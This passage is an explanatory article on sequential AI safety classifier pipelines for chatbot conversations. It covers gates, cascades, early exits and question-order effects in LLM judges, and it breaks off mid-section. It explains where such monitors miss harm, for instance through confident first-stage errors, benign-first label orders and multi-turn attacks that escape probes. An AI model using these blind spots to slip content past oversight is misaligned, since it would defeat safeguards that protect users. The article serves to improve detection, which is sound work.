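# Order effects and early termination in sequential safety classification pipelines

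## What a sequential safety classifier does and where it can miss

A safety classifier is a program that reads a conversation between a person and an AI chatbot, or a single chatbot reply, and labels it as, for example, an ordinary task, a sign of self-harm, or a request for help with a weapon. The program is often a language model, the kind of AI system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with a prompt that describes what to look for. A *sequential pipeline* runs several questions or models one after another on the same item, and each one is a *stage*. Many pipelines stop once an answer seems to settle the label, which is called an *early exit*. Early exits save a lot of computing, but if a harmful conversation exits early with a harmless label, the later stages never check it.

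### Why sort conversations, and why in stages

Companies sort conversations to catch misuse and to notice users in danger, and they are under pressure to do it better. Twenty-one American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on December 3, 2026, complaining that many chatbot services keep failing to flag or cut off conversations with obvious warning signs (ABC News, *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, 2026). Researchers sort conversations to learn how people use chatbots and how often something goes wrong. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) searched more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs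 or take over their decisions.

No team of people could read that much, and privacy is a reason not to try. Phang and colleagues analyzed ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. Where people do read conversations, reviewing in stages limits how many they read. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which automated systems scan activity at scale, trained reviewers with limited access look at what the systems flag, and a small subset of cases is investigated in depth.

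Running a slow, careful judge on every reply would also be expensive, and it would make every user wait for the sake of a very few. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) while keeping down computing costs and the number of innocent conversations they interfere with, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Checking a live reply also takes time. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for such checks, examines a reply in chunks of 200 tokens by default. *Exstill* (2026) notes that larger chunks mean fewer checks but a longer wait for the first words.

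### Three ways to stop early

A *gate* is a stage where a "no" makes the pipeline skip later questions and record them as negative. Phang and colleagues built a gated pipeline with five broad classifiers, which look for themes such as loneliness or dependence, and twenty narrower ones, which look for particular cues, such as the chatbot using a pet name. Each narrow classifier is tied to one or more broad ones. If none of those returns a "yes", the pipeline skips the narrow classifier and records a "no". The finished data don't distinguish this "no" from one that a model gave after reading the conversation.

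Some pipelines branch at every stage. In *A Fully Automated Pipeline for Conversational Discourse Annotation* (2025), a language model writes a tree of questions, then labels each utterance in a dialogue by answering them from the top down until it reaches a label. The model skips most of the questions for any given utterance, and a wrong answer near the top can send the utterance down a branch that does not contain the right label.

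The *first-match rule* gives an item the first label in a list that fits and does not check the rest. Computer scientists have studied it for decades as decision lists. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, defined a decision list as a series of pairs $(f_1, v_1), \dots, (f_r, v_r)$, where each $f$ is a test and each $v$ a label. An item gets the label $v_j$ for the smallest $j$ whose test is true. The last test is always true, so every item gets a label. Rivest described such a list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come early and the general patterns late. A list that opens with the most common benign label reverses this order by putting a general pattern before the exceptions.

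Some current pipelines put the general pattern last. The language-model judges in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) sort chatbot replies into six types and use a priority list when a reply fits more than one. "Compliance", meaning the chatbot did as the user asked, comes last and is the most common label, with about 1.07 million of 2.46 million replies. Even this order can hide an answer, because "refusal" ranks above "compliance", so by the list alone a reply that refuses and then answers anyway counts as a refusal. The judges also record "contains an answer" and "contains a refusal" as separate yes-or-no fields, so these mixed replies can still be identified.

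Overlaps can vanish without any explicit order, if the judge may give only one label. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* is a case in point: the 2026 study of that name had a model assign each conversation to exactly one of 40 topics, Programming and Mental Health among them. Someone who asks for help with code and mentions despair along the way gets one topic or the other. (The study used a separate prompt for content related to depression, so it did not depend on the topic label for that.)

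In a *cascade*, a small model handles most items and passes the rest to a larger, more expensive one. One common version accepts the small model's answer when that model is confident. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) tested this on identifying what a user wants. The small model passed 30% of the decisions to the large model, and the pair matched the large model's accuracy of 94.2% at 37% of its cost. On a different set of decisions, where the small model alone was right only 60% of the time, it passed along 94% of them and the cascade saved almost nothing. A confidence rule can't catch the small model's confident errors, because those items never reach the large model.

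Safety cascades in production usually screen all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute and send only what it flags to a stronger one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a 40-fold reduction in compute for a system with this kind of screen. When the screen passes a conversation as harmless, that decision is final because the stronger classifier never checks it.

### Exits that logic implies and exits that are guesses

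An early exit is *logically implied* when no later answer could change the label. *Shortening the Current Opioid Misuse Measure via computer-based testing* (Finkelman, Kulich and colleagues, 2013) tests such exits on a questionnaire that screens pain patients for misuse of their medication. The questionnaire has 17 questions, each worth 0 to 4 points, and a total of 9 or more is a positive result. If a patient has 9 points after seven questions, the computer can stop with a positive result because the other ten answers can't lower the total. If a patient has 4 points after sixteen questions, it can stop with a negative result because the total can reach 8 at most. On the records of 201 patients, this rule, which statisticians call curtailment, made the questionnaire 22% shorter on average and, as the rule guarantees, changed no result.

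Finkelman and colleagues also tried stochastic curtailment, which stops when later answers are merely unlikely to change the result. With a 90% certainty threshold, this shortened the questionnaire by 59%, to an average of seven questions. Three of the 86 patients whom the full version flagged came out negative. That may well be acceptable for a screening form, but stopping early relies on probabilities estimated from an earlier sample of patients. They warn that anyone who uses the method on a different population should recalculate those probabilities.

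In the opioid questionnaire, a positive label can be certain after three questions, but a negative label only after fifteen. The gap tends to be wider in safety pipelines, because one confirmed sign of harm is enough for "harmful", while "harmless" requires a "no" to every question. An early exit to "harmful" can therefore be implied by the answers so far, but an early exit to "harmless" is nearly always a guess. The exception is when questions are nested. For example, a conversation that mentions no weapon can't contain a request for help building one. The gate on pet names is not nested in this way, since a chatbot can call someone "honey" in a conversation that shows no loneliness or dependence.

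### One million conversations

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful. The *prevalence*, the share of all items that are truly harmful, is then 0.01%. This figure is plausible, since OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thinking.

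The pipeline has two stages. The first, a gate, passes 90 of the 100 harmful conversations and 10% of the benign ones to the second. The second stage catches 80% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones.

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 |
| Past the gate | 90 | 99,990 |
| Flagged at the end | 72 | about 100 |

*Recall* is the share of truly harmful items that the pipeline flags: 72 out of 100, or 72%. The other 28 are misses, ten of them at the gate and 18 at the second stage. The *false positive rate* is the share of benign items that it flags, here about 100 out of 999,900, or 0.01%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful: 72 out of about 172, or 42%. With prevalence $\pi$, recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$,

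$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, even a small $F$ outweighs the first term. OpenAI illustrates this with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The pipeline flags about 172 conversations when only 100 are harmful, yet it misses more than a quarter of the harmful ones. Someone who saw only the total number of flags would overestimate how common harm is and might not suspect that the pipeline missed any, because false alarms raise the total without reducing the misses.

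The pipeline's recall is the product of its stages' recalls (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), so even a perfect second stage would find only 90 of the 100 harmful conversations. False positive rates also multiply, which is a major benefit of the gate. If the second stage ran on every conversation with the same error rates, it would find 80 harmful conversations instead of 72, but it would raise about 1,000 false alarms instead of 100 and have to read a million conversations instead of about 100,000. Whether finding eight more harmful conversations justifies the extra false alarms and reading depends on what those conversations contain and who has to deal with the false alarms.

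Both stages in the example make a *forced binary judgment*, a yes or no with no option to answer "unsure" or give a degree. Each judgment depends on a *decision threshold*, the level of suspicion above which a judge answers "harmful". Lowering the gate's threshold makes it pass on more of the harmful conversations, but also more of the benign ones. At any threshold, a conversation that falls just below it leaves the pipeline at the same point and with the same label as one with nothing suspicious in it.

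Low prevalence also makes a guess look much safer than it is. In the opioid study, 43% of the patients scored positive, so it took some evidence to be 90% certain that a patient would score negative. Of the million conversations, 99.99% are harmless, so a rule that stops at 99% certainty would stop before the first stage, label every conversation harmless and miss all 100 harmful ones.

### When the order changes the label

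A pipeline can also miss harm when every answer is correct. Suppose that 40 of the 100 harmful conversations are also ordinary technical tasks. A user might mention a plan for suicide while asking for help with a spreadsheet, or ask for a standard script that they intend to use to track a former partner's phone. If a first-match list begins with "Is this an ordinary task?", the correct answer for these 40 is yes, so the pipeline labels them as ordinary tasks and never reaches the question about harm. It can then find at most 60 of the harmful conversations. If the question about harm came first, the pipeline would find all 100 with the same answers.

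This is an *order effect from the rule*: the stopping rule changes the final label, and would do so even if every answer were correct. The loss is proportionally much larger for harmful conversations. Suppose 400,000 of the million conversations are ordinary technical tasks, about the share that Sharma and colleagues found for software development among Claude conversations. Asking the harm question first lowers the count of ordinary tasks by 40, or 0.01%, while asking the ordinary-task question first lowers the count of harmful conversations by 40%. Asking the harm question first is safer, but that question must then run on all million conversations, and real judges make mistakes on some of them.

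An *order effect from the model* is a change in a model's answer to a question because of what came before it. One form is *anchoring*, the pull of an earlier number or verdict on a later judgment. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests for anchoring by having a language model grade an answer from 0 to 5, with or without a note of the score that an earlier judge supposedly gave. That score is a random number below 4, so a judge that worked independently would give the same grade either way. *Position bias* is a related tendency to prefer an option or label because of its place in the list.

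The two effects are easy to confuse because both appear as labels that change when the questions are reordered. One can isolate the rule's effect by asking each question about each conversation in a fresh prompt, storing the answers, and applying the list to the stored answers in different orders. Any label that changes then does so because of the rule. One can isolate the model's effect by holding one question fixed and varying what precedes it. A better model may shrink this second effect, but it would not help with the 40 conversations above, where the model's answers were already correct.

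People who build and study these pipelines can draw three different conclusions. One is that cheap first stages and early exits are worth their losses, because screening all the traffic would be unaffordable without them and careful design can keep the losses small. Another is that every conversation should be checked against every question separately, with the labels combined only at the end, so that no answer can prevent a later question from being asked. The third is that much of the problem comes from forcing each stage to answer yes or no, and that each stage should instead give a graded score so that weak signs of harm can still affect the final result.

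## The case for cheap first stages and early exits

The argument for first stages that use little computation predates chatbots and comes from face detection, where the targets are even rarer than harmful conversations. A face detector has to check a small window at every position and size in a photograph, and nearly all of those windows show walls, clothes or sky. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, tested a detector on images with 507 faces among 75 million windows, or about one in 148,000.

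### Finding faces among 75 million windows

Viola and Jones first built a single classifier from 200 simple measurements, such as whether the strip across the eyes is darker than the cheeks. It found 95% of faces and raised a false alarm on one window in 14,084. At that rate, 75 million windows would produce about 5,300 false alarms, or ten for every face. The classifier also took 0.7 seconds per image, and adding measurements to improve it would have made it slower.

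Viola and Jones split face detection into stages. The first stage uses two measurements and about 60 processor instructions. They lowered its threshold until it kept every face in a validation set (labelled images held back for tuning), at which point it also kept 40% of the image windows without a face. The detector permanently discards the windows this stage rejects and passes the rest to a slightly larger classifier, which does the same. The full cascade has 38 stages and more than 6,000 measurements, but the detector computes an average of only ten per window and handles 15 images a second.

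Their companion paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, explains why this can work. Designers can sometimes build a simple classifier that almost never misses if they accept many false alarms, even when no simple classifier would make few errors overall. Later stages can remove the false alarms. The finished detector found over 90% of faces with one false alarm per million windows.

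Each stage needs only modest accuracy. If each of ten stages keeps 99% of the faces that reach it and 30% of the other windows, the full cascade keeps about 90% of the faces and about 6 in a million of the other windows.

| Stages passed | Faces remaining (of 1,000) | Other windows remaining (of 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 980 | 90,000 |
| 5 | 951 | 2,430 |
| 10 | 904 | 6 |

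The ten stages together keep about 90% of the faces and six in a million of the other windows. They also take little compute, because the average window without a face goes through only 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + … ≈ 1.4 stages.

As in the earlier two-stage example, the rates multiply. If stage $k$ keeps a share $r_k$ of the targets that reach it and $f_k$ of the non-targets, a cascade of $K$ stages has recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$:

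$$R = r_1 r_2 \cdots r_K, \qquad F = f_1 f_2 \cdots f_K.$$

A 38-stage cascade that finds 90% of faces must keep an average of 99.7% of them at each stage. At 99% per stage, it would keep just 68% overall. Each stage needs to remove only about 30% of the non-faces that reach it to bring the overall false-alarm rate down to one in a million.

The formula holds only if each rate is measured on the items that reach that stage. Suppose two stages, tested separately on the same harmful conversations, catch 90% and 80% of them. In a cascade they would catch 80% if the better stage misses only conversations that the other also misses, and 70% if they never miss the same one. Multiplying the rates gives 72%, which assumes the misses are independent. False alarm rates also depend on the earlier stages. In Viola and Jones's face detector, later stages receive only the non-faces that got past the earlier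 ones. Viola and Jones trained each stage on those harder examples, and they note that later stages let through more false alarms at the same recall.

### Passing on whatever looks suspicious

Safety cascades are much shorter, often just two stages, so they lose less recall when the per-stage recall rates are multiplied. They differ mainly in which items the first stage passes on.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system that blocks exchanges in which Claude would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic began with a single classifier, a small Claude model trained to read each reply alongside the user's prompt as Claude wrote it. This classifier needed 50% more computing than Anthropic's previous safeguards.

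The team then put a smaller model, about a third of the size, in front of an updated version of this classifier. The smaller model passes what it flags to the larger classifier, and only the larger one can block an exchange, so a false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't interrupt the user. This let the team choose a low threshold, at which the smaller model flagged the vast majority of examples in Anthropic's internal test collections and passed on about 10% of traffic.

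The two-stage system needed 5.4 times less computing than the original single classifier. The updated larger classifier accounts for a factor of 3, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The smaller model still had to read everything, and it used 77% of the two-stage system's computing.

The production version replaces the smaller model with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic ran this version for a month as a shadow deployment, classifying real traffic without acting on the results. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of it, so the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the probe's score makes up 55%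 of the final score and the classifier's makes up 45%.

Anthropic's tests showed no loss of recall from these savings, but they produced too few serious failures to rank the systems. Anthropic paid testers to try to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions, and counted an attempt as a serious failure if it worked on more than five of them. The single classifier had two serious failures (0.0089 per thousand attempts), the two-stage version had five (0.0088) and the production version had one (0.0051).

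The team also used a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges that testers had written to draw out weapons information. On these, a cascade of a probe and a classifier missed fewer harmful replies than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. This is probably because a probe and a classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two classifiers of the same kind. Neither test measures recall on ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are rare and may look quite different from those the testers wrote.

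### Passing on only the doubtful cases

A first stage can also make the final decision at both ends of its scale. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built such a system to find prompts that ask Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. A probe gives each prompt a score $s$, and two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, decide what happens next:

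$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the larger model's answer} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

One way to find good thresholds is to rank all the prompts by score and start by assigning every prompt to the larger model. One then reassigns prompts to the probe from the two ends of the ranking, always taking from the end where this adds the least error. Sometimes the error falls because the probe correctly classifies a prompt that the larger model gets wrong, so a cascade can be more accurate than the larger model alone.

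Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized language model, had a lower error than Flash alone at about 1/50 of the cost. On its own, their chosen probe had a test error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash. They put the share of prompts that go to Flash at 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the result is weak evidence that the cascade is better than Flash. Its builders only need it to roughly match Flash for a small fraction of the cost, and the evidence for that is much stronger.

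The test error is a weighted average of error rates on nine kinds of prompt. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack because attacks are very rare in real use, although they make up about 38% of the prompts in the test sets whose sizes the paper lists. Averaging also hides differences between kinds of attack. The probe and Flash each missed 8.6% of short attack prompts, but the probe missed 26% of conversations that turn malicious over several turns, and Flash missed 14%. A cascade could miss many of these conversations at its "harmless" exit and still have a low average error.

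Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use the same kind of middle band inside a single probe. The calculation starts with an ordinary linear probe on the activations $\mathbf{z}$:

$$s = w_0 + \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{z}.$$

The program converts $s$ into a probability of harm. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, it stops if the probability is at most 10% or at least 90%. Otherwise it adds a term for interactions between pairs of activations and checks again, then a term for triples, and so on up to groups of five. Oldfield and colleagues train the terms one at a time and freeze the earlier ones, so the program has a working classifier wherever it stops.

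They tested this on WildGuardMix, a set of prompts labelled harmful or harmless, many of them deliberately difficult. With activations from Google's Gemma 3 27B model, the full polynomial had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 88.5, compared with 86.9 for the linear probe, but it has 257 times as many parameters. With early exits, the polynomial often did about as well as the full version with only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. The average gain is small, but on some categories, such as prompts about private information, the full polynomial was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the linear probe.

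Another of their tests shows a weakness of treating a confident "harmful" verdict as final. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts of which about 7% are toxic, the full polynomial caught 82% of the toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 8% of the others, for a precision of 44%. Oldfield and colleagues attribute the low precision mostly to different labelling rules, since many of the "false alarms" would count as harmful in their training data. Even so, if only 0.01% of prompts were toxic, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.1%. Later stages of a cascade can clear such false alarms, but only if a confident "harmful" verdict doesn't end the review first. When harm is rare, few items should score high enough to trigger that early exit, so checking them again should take little extra compute.

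### Predicting when a second look will help

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* that a probe's uncertainty is a poor guide to which items need the larger model. An uncertain score does not indicate whether the larger model would do any better. The probe can also be sure of wrong answers and unsure of right ones.

They propose to predict the benefit of calling the expert directly. For an input $x$ whose true label is $y$, the *delegation value* is

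$$v(x, y) = P_{\text{expert}}(y \mid x) - P_{\text{probe}}(y \mid x),$$

the probability that the expert gives to the correct label minus the probability that the probe gives to it. If a conversation is harmful and the probe puts the chance of harm at 10% and the expert at 90%, the value is 0.8. If the probe is right and the expert wrong, the value is negative. The true label is unknown when the system runs, so Pona and colleagues train a second probe on labelled examples to predict the value from the activations. When the prediction exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, the system calls the expert and uses its score instead of the first probe's.

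Two examples from the paper show the difference between calling the expert when the safety probe is uncertain and calling it when a second probe predicts a benefit. In one, a user asked a chatbot how best to damage someone's car. The safety probe classified the conversation as low-stakes with high confidence, so a rule based on uncertainty would not have called the expert. The second probe predicted a benefit, and the expert corrected the mistake. In the other, the input was a routine report on a wrist scan. The safety probe correctly classified it as low-stakes, and the expert got it wrong. The uncertainty rule would have called the expert, but a rule based on the second probe's prediction would not have.

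The test data came from four collections, including medical notes and conversations with chatbots. The label was "high-stakes", which is broader than "harmful", and about half of the inputs carried it. The main baseline was an earlier method that sends a fixed share of each batch to the expert, choosing the inputs whose scores are nearest the middle. When both methods could call a strong expert on up to 35% of inputs, the new method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate. With an expert that was worse on average than the probe, the gain was 6.6 points. The new method called this weaker expert on only about 35% of inputs when allowed 80%, because further calls did not help.

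The threshold comes with a guarantee. A team can set a limit $\alpha$ on the share of inputs that go to the expert, or on the share of wrong labels, together with a failure probability $\delta$. The procedure tests candidate thresholds on held-out data and keeps those that pass, so that

$$\Pr(\text{true rate} \le \alpha) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Pona and colleagues checked the guarantee for wrong labels on 500 random splits of their data, with a limit of 20% and an allowed failure probability of 10%. Their method exceeded the limit in 5.6% of the trials. A simpler method, which accepted any threshold that looked good enough on the held-out data, exceeded it in 43.6%. However, their method found no threshold it could certify in a third of the trials. When it did find one, it sent 45% of inputs to the expert on average, compared with 21% for the simpler method.

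Both guarantees assume that the held-out data and future inputs are independent draws from the same population. A new kind of misuse, or a change in who uses the chatbot, can break that assumption. The limit on wrong labels has a further problem when harmful conversations are rare. A system that labels every conversation harmless would meet a 20% limit, just as it would meet the 99% certainty rule described earlier. This problem does not show up in test sets where half the items are high-stakes. A team could instead limit the misses among harmful items, but it would need a large labelled sample of harmful items from its own traffic. The limit on expert calls needs no labels, so rarity does not affect it.

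### When the cheap model is confidently wrong

The people who build cascades have several answers to the objection that a cheap model's confident errors never reach the larger model.

One way to set the first stage's threshold is to ignore the model's confidence and count its misses. Viola and Jones lowered their first threshold until the stage missed no faces in the validation set. A weak first stage then has to pass on more items to meet the same recall target, so the later stages do more computation. How many harmful conversations real gates miss has to be measured.

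Another answer is that confident errors often have a cause that engineers can fix. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on attack prompts surrounded by a great deal of harmless code. A simple probe that averages over the whole prompt missed 99% of them, because averaging dilutes a short harmful passage. Their chosen probe, which scores every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest score, missed 3%, even though they trained it only on shorter prompts. Replacing the probe with a language model does not guarantee better results. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model they tried, missed 55% of the same prompts.

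Oldfield and colleagues compared their probe's probabilities with how often prompts were actually harmful, and found a reasonably good match at every exit. This supports early exits on data like WildGuardMix, but is weaker evidence for using them on unfamiliar prompts. Pona and colleagues' second probe addresses confident errors most directly, as the example of the damaged car shows, but it is far from reliable. With the strong expert, the rank correlation between predicted and actual delegation values was only 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

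All of these remedies need labelled harmful examples that resemble those the system will receive. Kramár and colleagues could fix the failure on long prompts because they had built a test set of long prompts. If nobody has collected examples of a kind of harm, the first stage can pass it as safe without affecting any measured error rate.

The most persuasive argument for a cheap first stage is that it helps a company on a limited budget get more harmful conversations to its best classifier. Suppose the company can afford to run that classifier on only 5.5% of traffic. If it chose the traffic at random, the classifier would check five or six of the 100 harmful conversations in the earlier example. A cheap first stage with 90% recall would pass it 90. The first stage would miss ten, but random selection would miss about 94. This argument is strongest for live traffic on a large chatbot. A researcher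 sorting a few thousand stored conversations may be able to ask every question about each one, especially if several questions share a prompt.

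## The case for asking every question separately

Putting several questions in one prompt saves money, but it also lets each answer affect the next. Pollsters have dealt with the same problem in people for decades, and some researchers now treat a language model that labels text as a survey respondent. Applied strictly, this approach means giving every question its own prompt.

### How one question changes the next answer

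In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were each honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. When each man came first, 50% trusted Clinton and 68% trusted Gore, a gap of 18 points. When each came second, the figures were 57% and 60%, a gap of 3 points.

This is *carryover*, in which one answer pulls the next towards it. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, call it a consistency effect and repeat the usual explanation that people saw the two men as similar. Question order can also push answers apart, a *contrast* effect. In a 1995 poll about the Republican leaders Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, Dole's lead grew from 21 points when each man was asked about first to just over 30 when each was asked about second. Sometimes both answers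 move the same way. In a 1996 poll about racial hostility, people saw more hostility in whichever group they judged second. Because the effects differ in direction, no fixed correction for question order will work.

Contrast can also appear between a specific question and a general one. According to CBS News, people who have just accepted abortion in particular circumstances are less willing to say they approve of it in general. *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020) tested this effect and one other on 25,640 people in 12 countries. The abortion effect appeared even in some countries where the paper's theory of contrast did not predict it, so its cause is still uncertain.

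In the Clinton–Gore poll, about 22% of those who answered yes or no gave different answers about the two men, whichever question came first. A check on how often the two answers agreed would have missed the order effect.

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a simple model of carryover. With probability $r$, a respondent repeats the first answer, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares who say yes when each question comes first, the share who say yes to B after answering A is

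$$p_{B \text{ after } A} = r\,p_A + (1-r)\,p_B.$$

With $r = 0.42$, the model matches the Clinton–Gore figures to within a point. But it is a poor general law because it predicts larger order effects when $p_A$ and $p_B$ are further apart, and Kang notes that human surveys show almost no such relationship.

The model still helps show how carryover could affect a safety classifier. The second stage in the earlier example catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of benign ones. Suppose it repeats the previous answer 10% of the time, and the previous question was about a different sign of harm. It then catches only 72% of harmful conversations after a "no", and after a "yes" it flags about 10% of benign ones, a hundred times as many as before.

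### Anchors and lists of options

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number can anchor people's estimates. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who got a 10 and 45% among people who got a 65. In another experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from there.

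*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large average effect of 0.83 standard deviations. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or measured something different from what was being judged. An earlier verdict on the same conversation is not random, so it might be a strong anchor, but the answer to a quite different question might have a weaker effect.

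Verdicts also affect how people see the evidence. *How Evaluations Bias Subsequent Judgments* describes an experiment in which people who reached a verdict in a complex hypothetical legal case changed their evaluations of the arguments to fit it. The same problem could arise in a pipeline where the question of whether a conversation is harmful comes before questions about particular signs of harm.

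The order of the options within a question usually matters less. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analyzed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys. Each experiment offered half the respondents two options in one order and the rest the same options in reverse. Putting an option last raised its share of responses by 2.2 percentage points on average. Order had no statistically significant effect in 79% of the experiments, favored the last option in 19% and favored the first in 2%. The shift was larger for questions that were hard to understand and for those that came late in a long survey.

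Holbrook and colleagues explain these shifts by *satisficing*, which means settling for the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. The respondent, in effect, exits early. They mainly advise rotating the options routinely, so that no option always benefits from its position.

### When people label offensive tweets

People who label text for AI companies and researchers show order effects too. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned each of 917 people to one of five layouts for labeling tweets. The participants labeled 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither, and each tweet received three labels in each layout.

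| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each tweet, hate speech and then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each tweet, offensive language and then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

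In Kern and colleagues' study, annotators flagged the fewest tweets when they assigned both labels on the same screen. When they instead went through all the tweets for one label and then again for the other, the share marked as offensive language was 59.0% if that label came first and 54.4% if it came second. Tiredness may explain part of that drop. Of the classifiers trained on each set of labels, those trained on the single-screen labels were the worst at detecting offensive language.

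The tweets have no agreed correct labels, so the extra flags may be extra mistakes. An earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues cite found the opposite for offensive language, with 40% of tweets flagged on a single screen and 34–35% on separate ones.

Surveys give better evidence that separate questions improve accuracy. Pew Research Center (2019) ran a randomized experiment with 4,581 American adults, comparing a list where people tick everything that applies with a yes-or-no question for each item. People said yes to more items when each had its own question, and Pew concluded in *When Online Survey Respondents Only ‘Select Some That Apply’* that separate questions gave more accurate results. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* lists differences between the two formats from 0.05% to 24%, with 7.3% in Pew's experiment. MeasuringU considers it premature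 for researchers who test products to adopt Pew's policy of preferring separate questions.

Labels can also depend on the previous item. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn's *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* found this in three collections of human labels. Giving one item a label sometimes made the same label more likely on the next item, and sometimes less likely. This is a reason to be cautious about putting several conversations in one prompt.

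### Why a language model might do the same

A language model computes each token from all the text before it. If a pipeline asks its questions one after another in a single chat, that text includes the model's earlier answers. For a conversation $x$, a separate query gives the first of these probabilities, and a second question in the same chat gives the other:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x, q_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{yes} \mid x, q_1, a_1, q_2).$$

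Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the questions and $a_1$ is the model's first answer. If $a_1$ is wrong, the model may treat it as a fact about the conversation when it answers $q_2$. Models also learn from human writing, and people seldom call something ordinary homework and then, a line later, call it a sign of serious danger. A second answer that agrees with the first may therefore be the more likely text.

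A list of options can create an imbalance even without an earlier answer. Most language models can process each token using only the tokens up to that point, not later ones. The model therefore processes the third option with the first two as context, but the first without the others.

Some of the explanations for these effects in people do not apply to models, which do not get tired or have to remember options that an interviewer read aloud. Greater ability may not protect a model completely, though. In the Gallup experiments, the average shift was 2.9 points among people who had not finished high school and 0.6 among people with some college education, but the study in 12 countries found that education made no difference to question-order effects. Only experiments on current models can show whether they show such effects, and how strongly.

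### One query per label

*Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) proposes Independent Probability Assessment, which asks a model a separate yes-or-no question about each label instead of asking it to choose from a list. For a scientific paper, one query gives the abstract and asks whether the main contribution is a "Technical Advance", and another gives the same abstract and asks about "New Finding". No query contains the other labels or their answers.

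The method uses the probability that the model assigns to "Yes", which carries more information than the answer alone. If this probability is $y_i$ for label $i$, the method divides each by the total so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{y_i}{y_1 + y_2 + \dots + y_k}.$$

The *R-score* then measures how far these $k$ numbers are from an even split:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log\left(\frac{p_i}{1/k}\right).$$

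An R-score of 0 means the model can't tell the labels apart. With three labels, the maximum is about 1.1. Li counts scores of 0.7 or more as highly reliable (0.7 corresponds to probabilities of about 90%, 5% and 5%) and scores of 0.36 or less as unreliable (0.36 corresponds to about 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%).

Li tested this with three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 816 biomedical papers that experts had sorted into three types. The table gives the share of papers with an unreliable score. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

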